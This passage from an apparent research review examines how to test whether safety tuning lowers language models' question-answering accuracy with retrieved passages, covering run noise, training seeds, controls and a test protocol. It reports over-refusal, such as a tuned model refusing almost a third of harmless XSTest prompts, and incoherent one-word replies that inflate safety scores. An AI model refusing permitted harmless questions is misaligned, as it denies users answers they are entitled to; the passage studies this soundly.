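Results depend by chance on both the questions chosen and the run, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, notes that when answers are sampled randomly, two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

In and colleagues used greedy decoding, which in theory always produces the same response to the same prompt. In practice it doesn't, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps two significant digits rounds 1.0 + 0.04 to 1.0, and adding another 0.04 gives 1.0 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.08, and 1.0 + 0.08 rounds to 1.1. The order in which graphics cards add numbers depends on the type of card, the number of cards and how many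 prompts they process together.

Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which a model wrote "know" in one run, when its probability was 49.75 percent and that of "have" was 43.91 percent. In another run it wrote "have", when the probabilities were 46.65 percent for "have" and 46.64 percent for "know". The two responses diverged from there. A demonstration in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a single prompt. The response changed at the 58th token when the model processed eight copies of the prompt together, but not when it processed 32 or 128. A test of one prompt can't establish how often this happens.

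Yuan and colleagues tested two of the models that In and colleagues tuned, R1-7B and R1-8B, on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, using greedy decoding and a common 16-bit number format. Across the combinations, the standard deviation of accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 was 1.0 points for R1-7B and 1.6 for R1-8B. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it was 9.2 points for R1-7B and 4.6 for R1-8B.

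If the same share of NQ answers were unstable, the standard deviation on 100 questions would be 2.3 to 3.6 points, because instability in single answers averages out less in a small test. This estimate is probably too high, though nobody has measured the instability on NQ. Finding a fact in a passage takes less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so there are fewer places for a response to diverge.

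Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit numbers for a single greedy run, since these removed nearly all of the variation. They also recommend sampling several responses per question and averaging the scores. Miller prefers averaging and warns against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, just to reduce noise. For example, if tuning lowers a reader's chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly from 51 to 49 percent, greedy decoding would change the score from 1 to 0, while averaging many sampled answers would show a drop of about 0.02.

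With K answers per question, the variance of the difference is

Var(Δ) = ( ω² + (σ₀² + σ₁²)/K ) / n

where ω² is the variance across questions in the true effect of tuning, and σ₀² and σ₁² are the average variances of the untuned and tuned readers' answers to the same question. Only the part that comes from varying answers shrinks as K grows. According to Wang, this part is usually the larger one, so averaging can help a great deal. For HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models at about 50 percent accuracy must differ by 8 points to be significantly different in a paired test with one answer each. Averaging reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

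Researchers seem to underestimate the combined noise in typical evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that published standard errors are 40 to 60 percent too small. A reported standard error of 3 points would then be between 5 and 7.5 points.

### Training seeds

Even a significant result in a large test would show only that two particular models differ, not that safety tuning caused the difference. Tuning also involves chance. The random seed is a number that determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, so a second run with another seed gives a slightly different model.

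NQ scores appear to be sensitive to the training seed. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed and found significant differences on NQ more often than the random choice of questions would produce. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, such differences were rarer than expected. The comparison may overstate the problem for a method like ALTTRAIN, which makes only a small correction to a finished model, but it shows that the p-value from McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training seeds.

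Singh found something similar when comparing two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which each use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's parameters. Drawing a different sample changed which method came out ahead in 5 of 8 comparisons.

The rerun of SafeSearch by Shen and colleagues may be an example of this from safety training, since it showed gains on some question sets and losses on others. The choice of questions can't explain the 7.8-point gain on TriviaQA with Llama, which is more than three standard errors even if 30 percent of the questions changed outcome.

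A tester can measure this variation by tuning several copies of the model with different seeds, then compare the spread of their scores with the average change from the untuned model. Tuning more copies with the same settings on only harmless examples would also help. If those copies lose as many correct answers, the loss comes from the extra training and not from its safety content. In and colleagues report one NQ score per method and model size, so their results can't separate the effect of ALTTRAIN from that of the seed.

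### Errors in reference answers

Some NQ reference answers are wrong, outdated or incomplete. Most of these errors have little effect on a paired comparison, because both readers are scored against the same references. If both answer correctly and the reference is wrong, both get 0 and the question adds nothing to the measured difference. The errors mainly make real differences look smaller. If 10 percent of the questions can't be scored as correct for either reader, a true loss of 3 points is measured as 2.7.

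An error in the reference answers matters more when tuning changes which acceptable answer the reader gives. If a question has two correct answers but the reference lists only one, a reader that switches from the listed answer to the other after tuning is marked wrong, although its new answer is also correct. In a test with 100 questions, two such cases would account for a third of ALTTRAIN's largest drop.

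Grader errors reduce precision more than reference errors do, because the grader may misjudge one reader's answer and not the other's. If it marks 4 percent of answers wrongly, independently for each reader, the share of questions that seem to change outcome rises from 10 to about 16 percent. A non-inferiority test with a two-point margin would then need about 2,500 questions instead of 1,550. The software that extracts the final answer from a response can have an even larger effect. In a small experiment, Singh changed only this step, and one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

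Only questions whose scores changed affect the difference, so a tester can check the scoring by reading just those answers. In a test the size of ALTTRAIN's, that might mean reading 10 or 20 pairs of answers for each model. Others could do the same only if researchers published the individual answers along with the totals.

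## Whether the usual test could reveal a loss

A larger sample makes a test more precise, but it can't reveal a loss unless safety tuning affects the answers to the questions in the sample. A test on NQ could miss both kinds of loss that critics of safety tuning predict, because retrieved passages can supply facts the model has forgotten and few NQ questions sound alarming enough to cause a refusal.

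### How passages can hide lost knowledge

Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked each model their 1,000 harmless questions in three conditions. They used MIRAGE, a benchmark that Park and colleagues published in 2025. It comes with its own passages, so the scores don't depend on a retriever. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No passages | Oracle passage | Mixed passages |
|---|---|---|---|
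| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3 | 90.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 87.8 | 20.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2 | 84.4 | 28.3 |
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6 | 91.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6 | 82.4 | 24.1 |

A model has to recall the answer when it gets no passages, but only has to read it when it gets an oracle passage. The mixed condition adds distractors, which are passages that don't answer the question, so the model also has to work out which text to use.

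Distractors alone probably don't explain the low mixed scores. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the Llama model in the table, correctly answered 65.2 percent of An and colleagues' questions from five retrieved passages, many of which must also have been irrelevant. MIRAGE's mixed prompts cap the amount of text that contains the answer, so some of them may lack what the model needs.

The first two columns show how little these models depend on memory when they have the right passage. Damage to their recall would barely affect the oracle scores. The same is true to a lesser degree of ordinary retrieval, where accuracy is roughly

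accuracy = h · r + (1 − h) · m

Accuracy with passages is hr + (1 − h)m, where h is the share of questions whose passages contain the answer, r is the model's accuracy on those questions, and m is its accuracy on the rest, which it must answer from memory. If safety tuning lowers only m, accuracy with passages falls by only (1 − h) times as much.

A tester can find such a loss by running the model before and after tuning, both with and without passages. In an invented example, 850 of 1,000 questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and the model gets 90 percent of those right both before and after tuning. It can recall 40 percent of all 1,000 answers before tuning and 28 percent after.

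| Reader | Correct without passages | Correct with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 400 | 765 + 60 = 825 |
| Tuned | 280 | 765 + 42 = 807 |
| Change | −12.0 points | −1.8 points |

The tuned model has lost almost a third of what it could recall, but with passages its score is only 1.8 points lower. A test with 1,000 questions, ten times as many as ALTTRAIN's, might not detect this drop, because its margin of error is about 2 points if 10 percent of outcomes change. The drop disappears if the prompt restricts the readers to the passages and they use nothing else. It would also disappear in a test like An and colleagues', where every question comes with a passage that contains the answer.

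A company whose retriever rarely fails may not care about this hidden loss, since its users still get nearly all their answers. But if its documents covered only half the questions, the same tuned model would lose 6 points.

Retrieval also hides differences between models. In *Chinese SafetyQA*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 short factual questions about subjects such as law, health and computer security. Without retrieval, Qwen2.5-72B answered 58.6 percent correctly and Qwen2.5-3B answered 28.5 percent. Retrieval helped the small models more, which substantially narrowed the gaps. If retrieved passages can make up for much of the difference between 3 and 72 billion parameters, they could also make up for a modest loss from safety tuning.

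MIRAGE is a poor choice for the closed-book cells because the models start with such low scores. If tuning removed a quarter of what Llama-3.1-8B can recall, its score would fall from 4.5 to 3.4 percent, or about 11 questions in 1,000. The score could fall much further on questions that the untuned model answers correctly about half the time.

Random passages can suppress answers that a model would give without passages, so they are not a substitute for an empty prompt. On harmful questions, Ministral gave the expected answer 26.0 percent of the time without passages and 0.9 percent of the time with random ones. The model could still produce the answers, but the instruction to use only the documents, together with documents on other subjects, mostly prevented it from doing so.

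A multiple-choice version of the closed-book questions can help explain a loss. Tan and colleagues found that models did much better on the same questions when they could choose from a list than when they had to produce the answer. Guessing must account for some of the difference, but they argue, based on the models' confidence, that the options also act as a cue. If tuning lowered the short-answer score but not the multiple-choice score, the model would probably still have the facts but find them harder to recall.

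### Harmless questions on sensitive subjects

ALTTRAIN made R1-7B refuse almost a third of the XSTest prompts without changing its NQ score. The score did not reflect this large change in behaviour because NQ questions rarely triggered refusals.

More NQ questions would not solve this. Suppose that 2 percent of them touch on something alarming, that the tuned reader refuses 30 percent of those, and that the untuned reader would answer 75 percent of the refused questions correctly. The loss is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.75, or 0.45 percentage points. If tuning changes 10 percent of outcomes, a test would need about 30,000 questions to detect that loss reliably, and NQ's development and test sets together contain fewer than 16,000. On a set of only alarming questions, the same reader would lose 22.5 points, and a few hundred questions would be enough to detect the loss.

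A better test would add harmless questions about medicine, chemistry, crime and security, such as which drug treats a paracetamol overdose (acetylcysteine) or which nerve agent a cult released on the Tokyo subway in 1995 (sarin). The questions need short answers checked by experts, because reference answers are more likely to be wrong in specialised fields. Each question could also be paired with a less sensitive question of similar form and difficulty, such as which vitamin treats scurvy. If tuning lowers accuracy only on the sensitive questions, their subject is the likely cause.

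The passages should come from an ordinary search, unlike the planted ones in RAGREFUSE, so that the test also measures how often alarming text turns up. The tester can then label each set of passages by whether it contains the answer and whether it describes violence, weapons or other dangerous material. A language model can do most of the labelling. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the documents for each harmful question contained enough to answer it. Of the 346 oracle documents, it found a full answer in only 200 and a partial one in 146, so a tester should not assume that a passage chosen as the source is sufficient.

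*Chinese SafetyQA* is one possible source of questions. GPT-4o wrote them using material from search engines, official Chinese websites and experts. The questions were then checked with language models and web searches, after which two human annotators reviewed each one and gave web addresses to support the answer. Of the project's 28 annotators, 36 percent had legal training. The questions include which ransomware spread through a Windows flaw called MS17-010 (WannaCry) and which bone disease athletes can get from a long-term lack of vitamin D (osteomalacia).

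The questions are about the right difficulty for the closed-book conditions. Tan and colleagues removed those that four leading models all answered correctly, and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters got 41 to 53 percent of the rest right. With 2,000 questions, the test could rule out a loss of about two percentage points if 10 percent of answers switch between right and wrong.

But the questions may not provoke many refusals. Of 38 models, 36 left fewer than 4 percent of them unattempted, counting incomplete answers as unattempted. Llama-3.1-8B, which refused about half of the harmless questions in RAGREFUSE, left only 0.75 percent unattempted here. This may be partly because Tan and colleagues screened out sensitive questions. Many of the rest are about dates and statutes, such as the year in which China issued its first regulation protecting people with HIV. The set also has no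 separate category for chemistry, and only 6.8 percent of it is about health. The set is better suited to testing knowledge of sensitive subjects than to testing over-refusal, and it is suitable only for models that handle Chinese well.

Tan and colleagues also compared seven models without retrieval, with a search for every question, and with a search only when the model chose to. Retrieval improved accuracy, though by less than on general-knowledge questions. Searching every time worked considerably better than leaving the choice to the model, which they attribute to the models' overconfidence. In a multiple-choice version, GPT-4o chose to search for only 3.2 percent of the questions and GPT-4o mini for 14.2 percent. If safety tuning changed a model's confidence, it would change how often the model searches, so a test of how well models read retrieved passages should supply passages for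 every question.

RAG-Safety-Bench could help with the missing subjects. Its harmful questions come from Wikipedia articles on topics such as explosives, poisons and fraud, which also contain many harmless facts. A tester could ask which country built the M47 bomb (the United States). The natural source is an article that also describes what went into the bomb, so the system would retrieve the answer and the alarming text together without anyone having planted them.

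### Separating safety tuning from other training

A fair test starts from one model and gives every version of it the same prompts and passages. It also needs a control, which is a copy of the starting model tuned with the same settings on equally many harmless examples. Subtracting the control's change from the tuned model's change leaves the part due to the safety examples:

(tuned − untuned) − (control − untuned) = tuned − control

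The untuned model drops out of the formula, but it is still worth testing because comparing it with the control shows the effect of extra training alone.

An experiment by In and colleagues comes close to such a control. They varied the number of harmless examples in ALTTRAIN. With 500 harmless examples, R1-7B became only slightly safer, yet its average on mathematics and coding fell from 72.6 to 68.0 percent. With the usual 100, it became far safer and scored 69.5 percent. The version that gained little safety lost at least as much accuracy, which suggests that much of the loss came from further training. R1-8B improved slightly with both versions, so the effect of extra training may differ between models.

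An apparent gain could even turn out to be a loss when compared with a control. S1-14B gained four correct NQ answers after ALTTRAIN and nine after SafeChain, which improved its safety much less. If a harmless control also gained nine, the effect of ALTTRAIN's safety examples would be −5 points instead of +4.

Harmful examples in ALTTRAIN end after a short verdict, while harmless ones contain a full chain of reasoning, so a control model tuned on the same number of harmless examples would train on far more text. A tester could add a second control matched on the amount of text. Harmless training can also weaken any safety training the starting model already had, so the control might refuse less often than the untuned model. The difference between the tuned model and the control would then overstate the refusals that tuning added.

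The table shows how earlier comparisons measure up.

| Comparison | Comparison model differs only in the tuning | Same prompts and passages | Control for extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues, ALTTRAIN | yes | probably | no |
| Zhan and colleagues, SafeSearch | yes | no, each agent ran its own searches | partly |
| Shen and colleagues, COMPASS | no | no, each agent ran its own searches | no |
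| Huang and colleagues, *Safety Tax* | yes | no passages | no |
| Cuconasu and colleagues, base and instruct models | no | partly, the templates varied | no |
| An and colleagues, released models | no | yes | no |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser, released models | no | yes | no |

SafeSearch includes a partial control. Zhan and colleagues trained a second agent on the same factual questions, but they did not replace the 12,204 harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the safety-trained agent saw more data.

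Comparing released models can be especially misleading because it doesn't show how making a particular model safer would affect its accuracy. Across the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench, those that read harmless passages better gave the expected answer to harmful questions less often, with a correlation of −0.70. With only five models, this link between accuracy and safety could be due to chance, and developers that train more capable models may also put more work into safety.

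In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence that training on harmless data can affect a model's performance. They used LoRA to tune four instruct models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets. Training on one of these, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on similar questions from 72.0 to 90.8 percent. If a developer mixed reading questions like these into a safety dataset, the tuned model might score higher on a RAG test even though the safety examples had made it worse at RAG.

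They also tested SafeLoRA, which limits the damage that harmless training does to a model's safety. It compares the changes from LoRA with the difference between the base model and its aligned version, and adjusts those that deviate too far. SafeLoRA isn't safety tuning, but it allows a comparison between models with the same starting point and training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safest version with SafeLoRA scored 18.7 points lower than ordinary LoRA on GSM8K and 6.3 points lower on science questions, but only 0.4 points lower on BoolQ. The gaps are somewhat exaggerated, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the ordinary version for its accuracy and the SafeLoRA version for its safety. Even so, a test that used only passage-based questions, like those in BoolQ, would have shown almost no loss.

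### Incoherent output and safety scores

A test of accuracy also has to check that the tuning made the model safer. Otherwise, unchanged accuracy might only mean that the tuning had little effect, as with SafeChain. But a drop in harmful responses can reflect damage to the model, because a model that can no longer write a sensible reply will not give useful instructions for a crime either.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this kind of damage after training on BoolQ and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models learned to answer in one word or letter, and some then did so regardless of the request. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when a user asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder.

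Whether such a reply counts as safe depends on the grader. Llama Guard marked that one unsafe, like many of the incoherent replies, although Vishnubhotla and colleagues think "safe" would have been the better label. A grader that looks only for harmful instructions would find none and mark it safe. Neither label is informative, because the model didn't recognise the request as harmful and decline it.

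Their safety scores for Qwen-3-4B moved far in both directions after training. Llama Guard marked 27.0 percent of the model's responses to harmful prompts as unsafe before this training. The rate was 48.7 percent for the most accurate version trained on ARC and 5.2 percent for the one trained on BoolQ. If the BoolQ version also gave mostly one-word replies, much of its apparent safety was an inability to respond.

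NQ might not reveal a loss, because exact-match scoring favors short replies. A model that had learned to answer everything in one or two words could still score well on NQ while being useless for most other requests.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's replies along with its safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, in their case GPT-2:

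perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability GPT-2 gives each token based on the preceding ones. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Garbled text scores much higher. Perplexity is less useful for RAG answers, since a correct answer such as "jet-black" can look improbable without the question. A tester should measure it on longer replies and read a sample by hand.

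Scoring responses with a second grader is also worthwhile. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, with a grader that checks whether the response does what the user asked. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness often fell during training while compliance rose.

### Testing a frontier model

Developers of frontier models can best isolate the effect of safety tuning, since they can keep a copy of the model from just before the tuning. The refusal rates that OpenAI and Anthropic report in their system cards don't isolate this effect, because they compare finished models, and successive releases differ in much more than safety tuning.

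Outside researchers face one obstacle with the test's harmful questions and another with its harmless ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their harmful questions would have violated the terms of service, and they invite researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. Harmless questions don't violate the terms, but outsiders can put them only to the finished model, not the untuned one. A developer could let an independent tester send questions to both models without releasing either.

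### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these requirements with the earlier ones on scoring and sample size.

1. Choose a starting model from just before the safety tuning. Before seeing any results, set the largest acceptable loss, for example two percentage points.
2. Tune three copies on the safety data and three on equally many harmless examples. Use a different random seed for each copy within a group and the same settings throughout.
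3. Check that the safety-tuned copies really are safer. Give all seven models harmful prompts with and without passages, use two graders, and count incoherent replies separately. If the rate of harmful responses has hardly fallen, choose a stronger tuning method before going on.
4. Collect about 1,600 questions of each of three kinds: ordinary search queries, harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and questions that require facts from several passages. Have experts check the answers to the sensitive ones. Run a small pilot to see how many outcomes change, and add questions if the share is above 10 percent.
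5. Retrieve passages once for every question and save the complete prompts. Label each set of passages for whether it contains the answer and whether it contains alarming text.
6. Run every model without passages, with the retrieved passages and with oracle passages. That makes about 100,000 answers, or several times as many if each model answers each question more than once.
7. For questions with alarming passages, run a second version in which harmless text on an unrelated subject replaces any alarming passage that isn't needed for the answer. If refusals fall, the alarming text caused them.
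8. Grade each answer as correct, wrong, refused or abstained, without telling the grader which model wrote it. Check a sample from each model by hand, along with the answers whose grade changed after tuning.
9. Compare the safety-tuned copies with the controls question by question, and report the untuned model's scores beside them. Give a confidence interval that allows for the differences between seeds, and publish the individual answers.

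The main results would then favour one view or another as follows.

| Result with retrieved passages | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The confidence interval rules out a loss larger than the margin for all three kinds of question | Accuracy survives safety tuning |
| The tuned copies refuse more often, mainly on sensitive questions, and are as accurate as the controls on questions that both attempt | Tuning costs answers through refusals |
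| The tuned copies give more wrong answers than the controls on the same questions, or abstain more often when the passages contain the answer | Tuning weakens the ability to answer |
| The tuned copies and the controls lose about equally many answers | Further training causes the loss, whatever the examples contain |
| The interval includes both no loss and a loss larger than the margin | No view, and the test needs more questions or more seeds |

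Refusals and weaker ability could also occur together, and the counts from step 8 show how much each contributes. If ability is weaker, the other conditions help identify which skill declined. Lower accuracy without passages suggests weaker recall, and lower accuracy with oracle passages suggests weaker reading. If accuracy falls only on questions that require combining several passages, the likely cause is weaker reasoning.
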